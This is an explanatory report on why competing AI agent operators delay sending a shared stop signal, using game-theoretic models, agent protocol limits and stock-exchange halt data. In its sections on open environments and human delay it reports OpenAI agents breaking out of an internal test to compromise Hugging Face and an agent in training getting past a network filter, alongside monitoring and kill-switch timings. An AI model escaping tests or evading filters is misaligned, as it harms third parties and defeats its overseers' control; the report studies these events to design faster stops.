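# Shared stop signals among competing AI agent operators: why each waits for another to halt first, and how to get a stop in time

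## What a shared stop signal is and why someone must use it first

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that plans a step, carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a payment account, checks the result, and repeats until it finishes its task. An *agent operator* is a firm that runs such agents and is responsible for what they do. When agents from several operators trade with one another, one agent's mistake can lead to orders and payments at other firms, and the effects can spread further from there. A *cascade* is a failure that spreads between operators through these transactions. A *shared stop signal* is a message that asks or obliges every participating operator to pause its agents.

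Someone has to send the signal, but the operator that stops first loses trade to rivals that are still running, may face claims for broken contracts, and takes the blame if the alarm turns out to be mistaken. Nobody seems to have published a study of firms deciding whether to halt interacting AI agents, so most of what is known about such decisions comes from stock exchanges, power grids, web certificates and blockchains.

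### How a fault crosses from one firm to the next

Trade between agents of different firms is still at an early stage. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government. They found that most agents in mid-2026 worked inside a single company or in narrow customer-facing roles, and that few firms deliberately connected agents to one another, even internally. Agents that trade with other companies often deal with humans. Walmart, for example, uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with human suppliers. Agent payments are developing faster. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases. A cascade with language-model agents at every link is therefore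 mostly a risk to prepare for.

An example from the same study shows how one could begin. A company sends an agent to buy server hardware on an online marketplace and lets it spend up to 20,000 dollars. During the negotiation, which takes days, a manager notices that the limit should have been 10,000 dollars and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The seller's agent sees no sign of a problem.

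Suppose the buyer trades on a marketplace where five competing resellers, A to E, sell servers to outside customers and buy from one another when they run short. A's agent, using an outdated limit, orders 400 servers from B when A's managers wanted 40. B has 150 in stock, so its agent orders 150 from C and 100 from D and pays deposits on both. C and D now run short. Their agents raise prices and order replacements from E, whose agent responds to the rising prices by buying ahead. Then B's invoice reaches A's payment system, which holds the correct limit and rejects the invoice. A's agent cancels. B's agent then cancels with C and D, and their agents cancel with E. The firms dispute the deposits, prices fall, and every agent that bought while prices were rising tries to sell at once.

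Only A's agent made an error, but two features of trade between firms let it spread. Each operator's logs cover only its own systems, so nobody sees the whole chain while it runs. And once an agent has committed its firm to a deal, the firm can't undo it without the other side's agreement, a dispute process or a court, all of which work at human speed.

Evidence that Reid and colleagues collected suggests that agents further down the chain would probably not catch the mistake. Barrak tested a pipeline in which one agent planned, another executed and a third criticised. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that when two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the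 time, so firms that run different models may still share blind spots. Neither study involved rival firms, which might catch more errors because they have credit checks and payment controls that a research pipeline lacks, or fewer because a seller has little reason to question an order that looks profitable.

### Halting, invoking and honouring

*Halting* means pausing one's own agents, which an operator can do without anyone's permission. If B halts as soon as A's order arrives, the fault spreads no further, but B misses sales and makes late deliveries. If B halts after its agent has ordered from C and D, the cascade continues without B.

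To *invoke* the shared signal is to send it to everyone. This can end the whole cascade, including the parts that don't involve the sender, such as the orders between C and E. All five resellers and their customers benefit, but the sender alone bears the *first-mover penalty*, the harm that falls on the operator that halts first and not on those that wait. Some of this harm comes from timing. The sender can hardly call for a pause and go on trading, so it stops at once, while the others may first want to ask their engineers and lawyers. In the meantime, customers who can't buy from the sender buy from them. The rest comes from having made the decision. If the signal was a *false alarm*, a stop invoked when no cascade was under way, every firm that lost business can blame the sender.

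An operator *honours* the signal when it pauses its agents after someone else has sent it. It loses less by honouring the signal than by invoking it, because its rivals are pausing too, so fewer customers leave, and it can point to another firm's message as its reason. It is also *free-riding*, because it benefits from a stop while another operator bears the greater loss of invoking it. Game theorists call this a *volunteer's dilemma*, in which one player can benefit everyone by acting at a loss to itself, so each player hopes that another will act. A designer can remove the choice of whether to send the signal with an *automatic trigger*, a rule that sends it when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Stock exchanges use a kind of automatic trigger called a *circuit breaker*, which pauses trading for a set time.

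Expense is only one reason people leave a stop unused. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies stop running systems, recounts an accident at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him, and none of them pressed the marked stop button, though they would have lost almost nothing by doing so. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The comparison is limited, because passers-by before five in the morning aren't firms with staff watching a dashboard, but the accident is a reason to doubt that firms will use a stop signal just because it costs them little.

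Pausing also differs from cancelling, which matters when designing the message. In the resellers' chain, the cancellations did as much harm as the orders, so an instruction to cancel everything would have spread the fault faster. A pause leaves orders, payments and cancellations as they are until people work out which to keep.

### Who can stop what

How far an operator's own halt reaches depends on who governs the other agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least amount of governance that any two interacting agents share.

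Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs every agent, so it needs no shared stop signal. It can stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to tools, roll back actions that have not yet taken effect, or switch to manual operation. Its halt can still miss helper agents, which may keep running after the agent that launched them stops. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend shutdown commands that pass down the chain, plus time limits that end any helper the commands fail to reach. A firm can also leave singular governance without noticing. If a customer starts using an AI browser to deal with the firm's service agent, the system now includes an agent the firm doesn't control.

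Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment and accept common rules, either negotiated among themselves or set by a mediator such as a marketplace. Each operator can halt only its own agents. If its terms and software allow, the mediator can suspend a participant, slow all traffic, impose a cooling-off period before deals become final, or pause the whole environment. The five resellers are in this tier. Their marketplace could carry a shared stop signal and specify in its terms who may send it and who must obey. But the marketplace can't stop trading elsewhere, so a reseller that also buys by direct contract or on a second platform can carry the fault there.

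In *open environments*, agents meet unknown counterparties on public infrastructure, and no authority governs them all. An operator can halt its own agents, cap their speed and spending, and refuse to deal with agents it can't verify, but it can't require anything of other operators. Perez recounts that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems, but it didn't know where the intrusion came from and had no way to tell the responsible operator to halt the rest. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. This was a break-in and involved no trade, but it shows the same limit on what one operator can do. Reid and colleagues conclude that in open environments no single operator can stop a cascade that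 spreads through shared infrastructure.

### What the agent protocols offer

Any shared signal would have to travel over some common channel, and firms already have several. Agent2Agent (A2A) is closest to trade between companies, since Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes its purpose as communication between "independent, potentially opaque AI agent systems". According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, version 1.0 lets one agent open a task with another and then follow, list or cancel tasks. The cancelling operation, CancelTask, acts on a single task, and only "if supported", according to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*. An older client library, documented in pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, treats cancellation as a request that may fail because the other agent has already finished or doesn't accept cancellations. In Agno, a framework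 for building agents, even a returned status of "canceled" does not prove that the agent has stopped, because it records the intention to cancel, according to Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*.

A cancel request would also fail between firms running incompatible versions. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that software still on version 0.3 receives an error when it contacts an agent that accepts only 1.0. On the resellers' marketplace, B could cancel its tasks with C and D one by one, but it has no task with E to cancel.

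The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to outside tools and data. Its current specification, dated 28 July 2026, came with an optional extension for long-running work. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks Extension* defines one method each for checking on, updating and cancelling a task, and the cancel method again applies to one task on one server. The July revision also removed sessions, according to the change list in Model Context Protocol (2026), so each request stands alone. An operator therefore can't halt an agent's dealings with a server by closing a protocol session. Either the agent must stop sending requests or the server must start refusing them.

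Identity security has come closest to a signal that firms share. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which sets standards for online login, approved three final specifications. The Shared Signals Framework 1.0 defines how systems send security events to each other. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) 1.0 covers changes to a user's session, and RISC 1.0 covers changes to an account's security, so that one service can warn others about a hijacked account before the attacker reaches them. Tulshibagwale (2025) explains on the blog of SGNL, an identity-software vendor, that sender and receiver can negotiate which types of event they exchange. A group of agent operators could plausibly define a "pause your agents" event and deliver it over this framework.

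They would still have to agree on what a recipient must do. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* describes the framework as serving "cooperating peers", and receiving a signal does not oblige anyone to halt. Making different firms' systems work together is also slow, even for ordinary login events. A companion profile meant to make CAEP implementations compatible was still being revised in mid-September 2026, when the working group decided to restart the profile's reviews, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). Those reviews take 75 days, so approval can't come before late November.

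None of these protocols lets one firm issue a stop that binds several others. Reid and colleagues found no standards body that had brought operators together to build one, and they consider it unclear what legal protection an operator would have for the interruption it caused. A *safe harbour*, a rule that shields a party from liability if it acted in a specified way, could provide that protection. Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none with a complete account of how to coordinate a stop.

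### Five operators on one marketplace

This example uses invented figures to illustrate the sender's problem. The five resellers trade on one purchasing marketplace, which carries a stop signal that any of them can send. Halting first costs an operator 200,000 dollars in lost trade, claims and blame. A cascade left to run costs each operator 1,000,000 dollars, spread evenly over 600 seconds. Real firms would hesitate, and some would refuse, but the simplest version assumes that all five pause as soon as anyone sends the signal, the losses end at once, and the four that honour it pay nothing extra.

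The cascade then costs each operator about 1,667 dollars a second, or 100,000 dollars a minute, and the five together 500,000 dollars a minute. An operator that sends the signal at the start pays 200,000 dollars and prevents losses of 5,000,000 dollars, of which 1,000,000 would have been its own. Sending is worthwhile even for an operator that cares nothing about the other four. But that operator does better still if another sends the signal, because then it pays nothing. Waiting a minute to see whether that happens costs it 100,000 dollars, half the cost of sending, and the other four face the same calculation.

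## Why each operator waits, and how long

How long the five resellers wait depends on what a single halt achieves. In the example so far, one halt ends the cascade because the marketplace relays the signal and every reseller pauses. If one halt weren't enough, the resellers would still hesitate, but for other reasons, and a designer who mistook the reason would fix the wrong problem.

### Which game the operators are in

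Game theorists classify such situations by their payoffs, meaning what each player gets for every combination of choices. The tables below list one operator's losses in dollars, so smaller numbers are better. They use the figures from the running example for halting first and for a cascade that nobody stops. "Halts" means that an operator both pauses its own agents and sends the signal.

If one halt is enough, the game is a volunteer's dilemma:

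| | At least one other operator halts | No other operator halts |
|---|---|---|
| This operator halts | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| This operator waits | 0 | 1,000,000 |

An operator should wait if it expects another to halt, and halt if it expects that nobody else will. Diekmann (1985) analysed this game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* and pointed out that it has no dominant strategy, meaning no choice that is best whatever the other players do.

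Now suppose that the marketplace can't pause anyone, and that the resellers have so many open orders with one another that the cascade ends only if all five stop. This is an *assurance game*:

| | All four others halt | At least one other keeps trading |
|---|---|---|
| This operator halts | 200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| This operator waits | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Free-riding is impossible here, because a single holdout keeps the cascade going. An operator that trusts the other four to halt will halt too. An operator that doubts even one of them will keep trading, because halting alone adds 200,000 dollars to a loss it suffers anyway. All five halting and all five trading are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what the firms believe about each other. The 200,000-dollar cost would probably shrink if all five paused together, since no rival would be open to take their customers.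 That makes a joint halt more attractive but doesn't remove the doubt about whether the others will halt.

In the third case each halt removes only part of the damage. Say that every operator that stops spares all five of them 100,000 dollars:

| | None of the others halts | All four others halt |
|---|---|---|
| This operator halts | 1,100,000 | 700,000 |
| This operator waits | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |

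Each operator now does 100,000 dollars better by waiting in both columns, although each would lose 700,000 dollars if everyone halted and 1,000,000 if nobody did. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Trust doesn't help, because an operator would keep trading even if it were certain that the other four would halt.

Archetti (2009), a paper in evolutionary biology, argues that researchers usually model shared goods as prisoner's dilemmas when many of them are really volunteer's dilemmas. The difference matters a great deal for a stop signal, because a firm in a volunteer's dilemma has a selfish reason to halt if it believes the others won't. A voluntary signal therefore has some chance of working, whereas it would fail in a prisoner's dilemma unless someone paid the firms to halt or penalised them for carrying on.

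Many markets will fall between the cases shown in the tables. Suppose a stop requires any three of the five operators to halt. Each operator then has reason to halt only if exactly two others will. If fewer will, its halt achieves nothing, and if more will, its halt is unnecessary. Operators in such a market both fear halting alone and are tempted to leave halting to others.

A designer can find out which case applies by replaying a past or simulated fault with one operator's agents switched off. If everyone's losses stop, the designer still has to check whether that operator saves more than its halt costs. If they stop only after more operators drop out, the designer can count how many it takes. If the marketplace can suspend accounts, the first table applies instead of the second, because one message then stops all five.

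### When operators can't see one another's choice

Suppose first that each reseller must decide once, without knowing the others' decisions. Let *b* be the loss an operator avoids if the cascade ends, *c* the loss it takes by halting first, and *n* the number of operators. Each operator would rather wait if the others were sure to halt, and would rather halt if the others were sure to wait. So if identical operators all behave the same way, each must halt with some probability between zero and one, and that probability must make each operator indifferent between halting and waiting.

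Let *q* be the probability that an operator waits. Halting costs *c* for certain. Waiting costs *b*, but only if none of the *n* − 1 others halts, which happens with probability q^(n−1). The two choices are equally good when

b × q^(n−1) = c, which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

Each operator therefore halts with probability 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and nobody halts with probability q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). Diekmann (1993) states the same value of *q* in other letters. In the running example *c/b* is 0.2, and the results for groups of different sizes are:

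| Operators | Chance that a given operator halts | Chance that nobody halts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 33.1% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 16.7% |
| Very many | close to 0% | close to 20% |

Larger groups are less likely to stop the cascade. For an operator to be indifferent between halting and waiting, the chance that none of the others halts must equal *c/b*, which is 20 per cent whatever the size of the group. The cascade continues only if none of the others halts and the operator itself also waits. Each operator usually halts when there are only two, but almost always waits when there are many.

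The equilibrium is also expensive. Halting costs an operator 200,000 dollars, and because each operator is indifferent between halting and waiting, waiting costs the same on average. The five together expect to lose 1,000,000 dollars, where one halt would have cost 200,000. About 669,000 of the expected loss comes from cascades that nobody stops. The other 331,000 is the cost of halting, which at least two operators pay in 54 per cent of cases because they halt in the same round.

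Firms don't make this decision at random, so the probabilities are better read as what each firm can reasonably believe about rivals whose managers, lawyers and contracts it can't see. Someone who knew more about a particular rival would predict its behaviour better than the formula does.

The simplest of the game's other equilibria are those in which one particular operator always halts and the rest always wait. There is one for each operator. Diekmann calls these "usually not attainable without coordination", since nothing in the game determines which operator should halt. The resellers could decide in advance by appointing a duty operator for each week. This would need little enforcement, because once the other four have made it known that they won't send the signal, the duty operator loses 200,000 dollars by sending it and 1,000,000 by not sending it. The arrangement fails if the duty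 operator doesn't notice the cascade, or if it would lose less from the cascade than from halting.

### When operators can watch and wait

A shared signal reaches everyone, so an operator can see whether a rival has already sent it. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, shows that players who can observe one another choose how long to wait, hoping somebody else goes first, even though the delay harms them, while players who can't either volunteer at once or never do. Economists call the waiting contest a *war of attrition*. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, applied the idea to a public good that one person provides.

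Let each operator lose *d* dollars a second while the cascade runs. If nobody stops it, it lasts *T* seconds and costs each operator *D* = *d* × *T*. In the example, *T* is 600 seconds, *D* is 1,000,000 dollars and *d* is about 1,667 dollars a second.

Take an operator that has not halted yet and is thinking of waiting one more second. The second costs it *d*. In return, one of the *n* − 1 others may halt during that second, and then it never has to pay *c*. If each of the others halts at a rate of λ per second, the chance of this is (*n* − 1)λ, and the expected gain is (*n* − 1)λ*c*. As before, identical operators must be indifferent, so the gain equals the cost:

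d = (n − 1) × λ × c, which gives λ = d / ((n − 1) × c).

For the resellers, λ is 1,667 divided by 800,000, so each has a one in 480 chance of halting each second. With five resellers, the chance that at least one halts is one in 96 each second, so the mean wait is 96 seconds. The cascade runs for more than a minute in 54 per cent of cases and for more than two minutes in 29 per cent.

The rate doesn't last for the whole ten minutes. After 480 seconds an operator can save only another 200,000 dollars by halting, which is exactly what halting costs. From then on nobody halts, and the cascade runs through its last two minutes unopposed. In general this point comes when the avoidable loss has fallen to *c*, at *T* − *c/d* seconds. The chance that no operator has acted by then is

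e^(−(n/(n−1)) × (D/c − 1)).

With five operators and *D/c* equal to 5 the exponent is −5, so 0.7 per cent of cascades go unstopped.

Each operator's expected loss is again *c*, because it could halt in the first second and lose 200,000 dollars, and it is indifferent between doing that and any other plan it might follow in the first 480 seconds. The group therefore expects to lose 1,000,000 dollars, the same as when the operators chose blindly, but the loss is made up differently. About 800,000 dollars is damage done while everyone waits, and nearly all of the rest is the cost of the one halt.

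Morath (2011), in *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance*, solves a two-player version with a deadline and finds the same pattern. The players give in at a constant rate, then neither moves for a stretch, and each expects no more than it would have got by volunteering at the start. In Morath's game, one player, chosen at random, must pay when time runs out, which makes the idle stretch half as long as it is for the resellers, whose cascade simply ends.

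Operators gain nothing on average from seeing one another's choices, but letting them do so cuts the share of cascades that run to the end from 13.4 per cent to 0.7 per cent. That would matter to the resellers' customers, who have no say in the decision.

### Smaller losses, slower halts

The same formula implies that making cascades less harmful can also make them last longer. Suppose the marketplace imposes spending caps that reduce each operator's possible loss from 1,000,000 dollars to 300,000, still spread over 600 seconds. Halting is then worthwhile only for the first 200 seconds, and during that time the operators halt at less than a third of the earlier rate. In about 54 per cent of cases nobody stops the cascade, and its average length rises from 96 seconds to 363.

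The caps also save the operators nothing. As long as *D* exceeds *c*, each operator's expected loss stays at *c*, or 200,000 dollars, because the longer wait adds as much damage as the caps remove. If *D* falls below *c*, nobody halts. If *D* is 150,000 dollars, for example, an operator would pay 200,000 to save 150,000, so all five let the cascade run and lose 750,000 between them, when a single halt would have cost 200,000. The game in the first table is then close to a prisoner's dilemma, although one halt would still be enough.

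Archetti's *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009) reports the converse effect, that raising the damage from failure makes it more likely that somebody provides the public good. It recommends deliberate risk as a way out of such dilemmas. That would be poor advice for a marketplace, which has outside customers to protect and can't be sure how much damage it would be adding. A marketplace can more safely lower both *D* and *c*, because the chance of no stop depends only on the ratio of *D* to *c*. If it caps losses at 300,000 dollars and also cuts the cost of halting to 60,000, the ratio is 5 again, the chance of no stop returns to 0.7 per cent, and each operator's expected loss falls to 60,000.

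### When operators differ

Real operators are never identical, and even a small difference between them can decide who stops first. *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994) studies a war of attrition in which players have different costs and benefits, everyone knows everyone's figures, and the game has a last moment. It finds that there is almost always a single reasonable outcome, in which the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost volunteers immediately and the others wait.

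The argument works backwards from the end. Suppose that halting costs reseller A 180,000 dollars and the others 200,000. After 480 seconds the others would no longer halt, but A would still halt at any time up to 492. At 480 seconds A knows that only it might still act, so it halts at once. Shortly before 480 seconds, the others would therefore rather wait for A than pay. A can work this out, so it gains nothing by waiting until 480 either. The same reasoning applies at each earlier moment, back to the first second, when A halts and the group loses 180,000 dollars. The million-dollar war of attrition appears only when the best-placed operators are exactly tied, or when nobody knows who they are.

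That is a serious objection to the symmetric model, but it requires every player to know the others' costs and trust them to reason back from the end. *Volunteering a Public Service* reports an experiment in which participants did not treat the backward-reasoning outcome as the obvious way to play. Competing firms also tend to hide their margins and contract terms, which determine the cost of halting.

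Bliss and Nalebuff's model fits that situation better. Every player gets the same benefit, but each knows only its own cost. Bilodeau and Slivinski summarise the result: players with higher costs plan to wait longer, so the player with the lowest cost acts first. Morath calls the outcome efficient in that sense. In the symmetric model, chance decides who acts. Both models still include a costly delay.

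Private costs also change the effect of group size, and the condition used above is enough to work out how. Suppose each operator's cost is an independent draw from a range that everyone knows. If the cascade is still running at the moment when an operator with cost *x* plans to halt, every rival must have a cost above *x*. The operator compares the loss from one more second with *x* times the chance that a rival gives in during that second. Solving this for every *x*, and averaging over who has the lowest cost, gives a mean wait of

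((n − 1)/n) × (expected lowest cost) / d.

The symmetric model has the same formula, with *c* in place of the expected lowest cost. The table compares three cases, each with an average cost of $200,000 and losses of $1,667 a second. It leaves out the ten-minute limit, which would change the two private-cost columns very little.

| Operators | All costs equal | Private costs, 100,000 to 300,000 | Private costs, 0 to 400,000 |
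|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 s | 50 s | 40 s |
| 5 | 96 s | 64 s | 32 s |
| 10 | 108 s | 64 s | 20 s |
| 50 | 118 s | 61 s | 5 s |

Adding rivals has two opposing effects. An operator with a given cost of halting waits longer, because someone else is more likely to go first. But a larger group is also more likely to include an operator with a low cost of halting. When all costs are equal, only the first effect exists, so larger groups take longer to stop. In the middle column, the two effects roughly cancel out. In the last column, where some operators can halt at almost no cost, the second effect is larger, and a market of fifty operators stops much sooner than a market of two.

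A designer worried about a growing number of participants should first look at which one would lose the least by halting, and only then at how many there are. Giving the signal to a party with few sales to lose would help, provided that party also suffers from the cascade or has another reason to act.

Operators may not want to find out how little they would lose by halting, though. In Morath's game, each player first decides whether to learn how much it would lose by conceding, and the other player can see whether it did so. When the deadline is short, a player that stays ignorant prefers to wait for the deadline, when one player is picked at random to concede. A rival that has learned its own loss would be low then concedes immediately, so ignorance works as a commitment to wait. When the deadline is long, both players prefer to know. Morath's result covers only two players and a random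 pick at the deadline, but it gives a reason to doubt that firms will volunteer for an exercise that measures how easily each could stop, if the results show everyone whom to wait for.

### Strategic delay and human delay

In the symmetric war of attrition, the first halt comes, on average, when each reseller has lost about 160,000 dollars, however fast the losses arrive. If the cascade does its full damage at a steady rate over 600 seconds, that takes 96 seconds; over 6 seconds, it takes 0.96 seconds. The chance that nobody acts is 0.7 per cent in both cases. Losses that start small and accelerate delay the halt. If the loss rate climbed steadily from zero to reach the same total over 600 seconds, each reseller would have lost 160,000 dollars only after 240 seconds.

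People don't speed up in proportion. Before an operator can weigh up its rivals, someone must notice the problem, understand it and have the authority to act. OpenAI has published some of its own times, which are useful because it runs the systems alone and had no rival to wait for, so the times include no strategic delay.

When a faulty change to OpenAI's internet address records cut off European customers in July 2025, engineers restored service for most of them within five minutes (OpenAI, 2025). Decisions about agents take longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring detects worrying activity in a research run. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and the company expects them to pause the run if they can't.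 When an agent in training got past OpenAI's network filter in September 2026, the alert arrived within fifteen minutes, but the teams took two and a half hours to cut off the experiment, according to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*.

A halt may also need time to take effect once ordered. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that its research systems must consult before a model produces output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports a maximum of 35 seconds between the stop instruction and the last output, a lag caused by stored permissions. OpenAI says it is working to reduce this to zero. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds start only when the instruction arrives, so they exclude the time needed to detect a problem and decide on it. The figure comes from OpenAI,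 and Clubic adds that no independent body has published a check of it. It also covers only one company's internal research, and a signal crossing five companies' systems could well be slower.

With these times, the two versions of the resellers' cascade differ greatly. The table assumes that staff at all five firms need five minutes before they can act.

| | Cascade lasts 600 seconds | Cascade lasts 6 seconds |
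|---|---|---|
| Mean wait for a first halt if operators act instantly | 96 s | 0.96 s |
| Last moment at which halting pays | 480 s | 4.8 s |
| The same, if a halt takes 35 seconds to work | 445 s | none |
| Chance of no stop with the 35 seconds and five minutes of staff time | 22% | 100% |

In the ten-minute cascade, a signal operated by people is slow but usable. The five minutes staff take to act cost each operator 500,000 dollars, more than twice what the war of attrition costs it, so better alarms and clearer authority to act would save more than ending free-riding. In the six-second cascade, the operators would hesitate for less than a second, but the damage is complete before anyone has read the alert. Even an instant decision would come too late, because the stop mechanism needs 35 seconds. Only software that is already watching could stop such a cascade, and it would need to halt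 the agents much faster than Control Room's upper limit.

An operator will halt voluntarily only if staff time and mechanical delay together take less than *T* × (1 − *c/D*), which is 80 per cent of the window in the example. If staff used them in full, OpenAI's two half-hour allowances plus 35 seconds would be short enough only for a cascade that took at least 76 minutes to do its damage. For September's two and a half hours, the cascade would have to last more than three hours.

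These figures assume that all five firms notice the fault at the same time. In practice one will notice first. For a while it can't count on any other firm to act, which should make it halt sooner, but it will also be less certain that the cascade is real, which gives it a reason to wait.

In slow cascades, the strategic wait becomes the longer of the two delays. A strategic wait of 16 per cent of the window equals the five minutes of staff time when the window is about 31 minutes long. If the same damage took six hours, the staff would still need five minutes, but the operators would spend nearly an hour waiting for one another to halt. Better alarms would hardly shorten that wait, but a lower first-mover penalty would, because the wait is proportional to the penalty.

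## How much business the first to halt loses

The running example assumes a first-mover penalty of 200,000 dollars, but a real operator would have to work out its own figure. It can estimate one part of the penalty, lost trade, from sales records. Stock exchanges offer a way to test that estimate, because one exchange often pauses a share while others keep trading it.

### Putting a figure on lost trade

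When an operator pauses alone, some customers don't buy at all and some buy from a rival. Others wait and place the same order later, which costs the operator little. A few of those who buy from a rival return only after weeks, or never.

Let *m* be the margin the operator earns in an ordinary hour, meaning its revenue less the costs it avoids by not selling. Let *t* be the number of hours it is closed while its rivals are open, and *a* the share of orders in that time that it loses for good. Finally, let *r* be the share of its usual business that stays away after it reopens, and *L* the number of trading hours before that business returns. Then

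lost trade = (m × a × t) + (m × r × L).

Suppose a reseller that earns 30,000 dollars an hour sends the stop signal, all five resellers pause, and the cascade ends. The other four reopen within minutes, but the sender needs an hour longer to check its orders and loses nine in ten of that hour's orders to its rivals, which costs it 27,000 dollars. One customer in twenty then stays with the new supplier for the next 80 trading hours, which costs the sender another 120,000. The lost trade totals 147,000 dollars, leaving 53,000 of the original 200,000 for claims and blame.

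In these invented figures, the customers who stay away matter far more than the hour of closure. Each additional percentage point of customers who stay away costs 24,000 dollars, nearly as much as the whole hour.

The sender's lost customers are also a gain for its rivals, which the earlier payoff tables left out. If the four rivals share the 147,000 dollars equally, each gains 36,750 dollars when the sender halts first. An operator that waits may then collect this gain as well as avoid the 200,000-dollar penalty, so the mean wait in the symmetric war of attrition rises from 96 seconds to about 114.

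### The New York Stock Exchange on 6 May 2010

In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) used *liquidity replenishment points* to slow trading in individual volatile shares. When a share reached one, the exchange paused instant order matching to give more buyers and sellers time to arrive. Other exchanges and trading systems traded the same shares and had no duty to slow down too.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share and futures prices were already falling on news of the European debt crisis. Shortly after 2:30 they fell more than five per cent further within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published twelve days later by the staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission, reports that about 86 per cent of securities stayed within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.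 The others fell more, and a few traded at one cent.

Some market participants blamed the replenishment points for part of this. They said that orders that would have waited at the NYSE went to other venues for immediate execution, and that the same selling pushed prices lower there because those venues had fewer buyers. Others said the pauses worked as intended and drew in buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The staffs endorsed neither view at that stage and listed the matter for further study.

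Their figures suggest that the first account, which is based on the NYSE's replenishment points, is a poor explanation for most of the worst collapses. About 70 per cent of the securities that lost 60 per cent or more were exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a single share. Nearly all such funds had their main listing on NYSE Arca, a separate exchange, whereas the replenishment points were part of the NYSE's own system. The points may still have deepened some of the other collapses.

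US exchanges normally have to pass an order on to another exchange that shows a better price, but a rule called *self-help* lets them stop if that exchange repeatedly takes more than a second to answer. Two exchanges declared self-help against NYSE Arca in the minutes before 2:40. Some observers thought this cut sellers off from Arca's buyers, and the staffs were considering whether it had hurt exchange-traded funds in particular.

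Arca hadn't chosen to pause, but the rule shows how an operator that does could lose more business than it expects. Other firms' software may treat a slow reply as a failure and send orders elsewhere. If a paused reseller doesn't answer, a buyer's agent could likewise drop it from its list of suppliers and leave it off long after it reopens. An automatic reply giving the reason for the pause and the expected reopening time would make this less likely.

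The replenishment points don't seem to have driven business away from the NYSE in the long run, at least by the exchange's own account, though it had an interest in defending them. It called them "a key selling point" to investors and listed companies, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures*, and gave them up only as regulators brought in price limits for the whole market. If the exchange was right, *r* can be zero or even negative, because some customers prefer a venue that is known to stop when prices swing wildly.

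### What happened when Deutsche Börse paused

A 1994 model by Subrahmanyam predicted that when only the main market faces a halt, traders switch to a smaller one and make its prices more volatile. *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?* (Clapham, Gomber and Panz, 2017) looked for this effect in the 30 shares of Germany's DAX index.

These shares trade mainly on Xetra, Deutsche Börse's electronic system, and on three rivals, Chi-X, Bats and Turquoise. When a price moves too far, Xetra replaces continuous trading with an auction. It collects orders for two minutes, plus a random period of up to 30 seconds, and then executes them at a single price. The three rivals had no such mechanism and kept trading, rejecting only individual orders with extreme prices.

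Clapham and colleagues found 3,048 of these interruptions between January 2011 and September 2015. They excluded 711, mostly because they were close to a scheduled auction or overlapped with another interruption, and compared trading before, during and after the remaining 2,337. The table shows averages, with turnover given per minute.

| | 15 minutes before | During the interruption | 15 minutes after |
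|---|---|---|---|
| Xetra's turnover, million euros | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Rivals' turnover, million euros | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Xetra's market share, averaged over interruptions | 66% | 79% | 68% |
| Rivals' price volatility, hundredths of a per cent | 9.1 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Rivals' bid-ask spread, hundredths of a per cent | 10.0 | 41.0 | 10.9 |

Xetra's turnover fell by 64 per cent, but its rivals' turnover fell by 86 per cent even though they were open. Volatility at the rivals also fell, so the disturbance did not spill over to them. Their bid-ask spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, quadrupled, which made it expensive to trade immediately.

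Xetra also seems to have lost little of the trade it postponed. Its turnover fell short by about 0.9 million euros during an interruption of two and a quarter minutes, then ran about 1.7 million euros above its earlier level over the next 15 minutes. Some of that increase might have come anyway, since the study had no comparison group of equally turbulent moments without an interruption. The study also didn't follow traders beyond those 15 minutes, so it doesn't measure the loss of customers who leave over weeks, the largest item in the resellers' estimate.

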